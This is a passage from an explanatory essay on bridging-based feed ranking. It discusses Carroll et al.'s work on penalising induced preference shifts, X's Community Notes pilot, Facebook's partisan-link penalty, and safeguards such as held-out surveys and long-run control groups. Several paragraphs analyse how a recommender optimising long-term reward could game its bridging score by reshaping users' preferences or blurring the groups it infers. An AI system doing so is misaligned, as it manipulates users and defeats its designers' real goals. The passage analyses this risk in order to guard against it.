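Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to limit the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders for shifting preferences beyond changes they treated as safe, such as those that would have happened without the recommender. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulation and still got engagement. Both studies used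 simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists but don't measure how strongly it would affect real people.

A bridging reward would probably have the opposite effect to the one Evans and Kasirzadeh found. It is hard to please polarised users with the same post, so a system that optimises for long-term reward would gain by making users more alike. It might do this by reducing hostility, which is one of the designers' goals, or by making people care less about politics, and the bridging score would rise either way.

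The system could also raise its bridging scores by blurring the groups it infers. In the earlier example of a note approved only by one side's 80% majority, the score stayed at 0.16 because the model separated the raters by side. If every rater factor were zero, the note would score 0.46 and pass as bridging. Rater factors shrink towards zero when the model has little evidence about people, and the feed controls much of that evidence. If the feed stops showing posts that divide people, the model gradually loses the information it needs to tell the sides apart.

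This second problem can happen by accident, even with one-step ranking. If a feed is full of recipes, the model's main axis of disagreement could become whether users like coriander instead of politics. A partisan post that appeals to both coriander lovers and haters would then look like common ground. To prevent this, a platform could keep collecting reactions to a random sample of political posts or ask some users about their politics.

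Creators can also exploit a model that keeps learning. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that people who post often can vary their effort as the algorithm learns about them. A creator might write careful posts until the model predicts high bridging scores for that account, then use the extra reach for partisan posts until the model lowers its predictions.

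One-step ranking is therefore safer, but it doesn't remove all long-term pressure, because companies also choose between versions of a ranking by watching results for weeks or months. When Facebook staff proposed a fix for the 2018 change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", referring to the measure of meaningful social interactions. A company that chose rankings by their long-run bridging score could unintentionally end up with one that changes its users.

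### Have platforms tried cross-viewpoint likes?

X's pilot, which began in June 2025, is the most direct attempt to apply bridging to posts. It starts with posts whose early likes suggest broad appeal, according to Axios. X then asks selected Community Notes contributors what they think of the post. The options include "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me", according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm.

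Asking for reasons is a good idea because it could help separate a joke that both sides enjoy from an argument that both sides respect. It would work less well once creators knew that "meaningful" counted for more, because people readily call things they like meaningful. The early-likes rule also leaves out posts that both sides would find valuable on reflection but don't immediately like, such as a fair account of an uncomfortable subject.

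X announced an update on 24 July 2025, when the pilot group was still small and random, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. These early accounts describe the pilot's design but give no results. Since the ratings did not affect a post's reach, creators had no reason to tailor posts to them, and the pilot could not show how creators would respond if they did.

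X's main feed still runs on predicted engagement. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of code that X published in December 2026, Mick reports that a like is worth 0.708 points and a reply between people who follow each other is worth 20, the same as about 28 likes. X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies, meant to remove the points they would earn from those replies, but Mick could not confirm that this part was active. The labels suggest that X is still dealing with the kind of behaviour that Facebook encouraged in 2018.

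Facebook has tried something closer to bridging across a whole feed by penalising links with one-sided audiences. Bruns (2026), in *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time*, describes a conference talk by Fabio Giglietto about 130,000 links shared in the United States over six years. Links with strongly partisan audiences reached fewer people, and the effect grew from the third quarter of 2020. Higher-quality news sources benefited. When Facebook withdrew the policy, the earlier patterns returned.

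So a platform can shift attention away from partisan links on a very large scale. But the study measured reach, not whether publishers became less partisan while the policy lasted. A penalty for a one-sided audience also differs from a reward for approval, because a link that both sides share in anger would not be penalized.

### Safeguards for a bridging feed

User surveys can catch problems that reactions don't show. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse in the few months since the change. The company later began favouring posts that users considered worth their time, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog. That may well have improved the ranking, but once survey answers help decide what people see, they become another proxy for creators to target and models to optimise.

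A platform therefore needs some survey questions that it never uses in training or ranking. For a bridging feed, it could ask users what reasons people on the other side would give for a policy, then compare the answers with the reasons those people actually give. This would measure understanding more directly than approval does. The platform would also need to let bad results stop a launch, since Facebook had early warnings about its ranking change in 2018 and kept it.

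The second safeguard is a long-run control group. A platform could leave a small random group of users on the old ranking for a year or more and compare them with everyone else. It could then give both groups the same feed for a week. If the groups still reacted differently to the same posts, the new ranking probably changed the tastes of the people who used it.

Comparing users of a bridging feed with a control group can't measure the effect of changes in what creators post, because both groups see posts by the same people. Suppose the feed raises understanding by 2 points by choosing better posts, but creators respond with worse ones that lower it by 3 points for everybody, including the control group. The comparison would show a gain of 2 points, even though users of the new feed are 1 point worse off than before. To measure the whole effect, a platform could introduce the ranking in only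 some countries or language communities, since most creators write for readers in their own. The estimate would be rough because there would be few communities to compare.

The third safeguard is to give bridging only a limited weight, with personal interest making up the rest of the score. This limits the damage gaming can do, but it doesn't favour honest responses over dishonest ones. In the table of creators' responses, attacking the hated company raised the bridging score by 7 points and explaining side A's reasons raised it by 4. Suppose each also lowers predicted personal interest by 1 point. If bridging has weight w, the attack improves the post's rank when 7w is greater than 1 − w, which means w is above 12.5%. The explanation improves it only when w is above 20%. At a weight of 15%, the creator has a reason to write the attack but not the explanation.

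A designer could instead require a certain share of the feed to pass a modest bridging threshold, with no extra reward for higher scores. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach that makes diversity a requirement on the ranking and still chooses posts that suit the user in other ways. In the table, a threshold of 5% would treat the attack and the explanation alike, and neither author would gain from a higher score. The attack would still be quicker to write, so the feed would also need a separate check for hostility.
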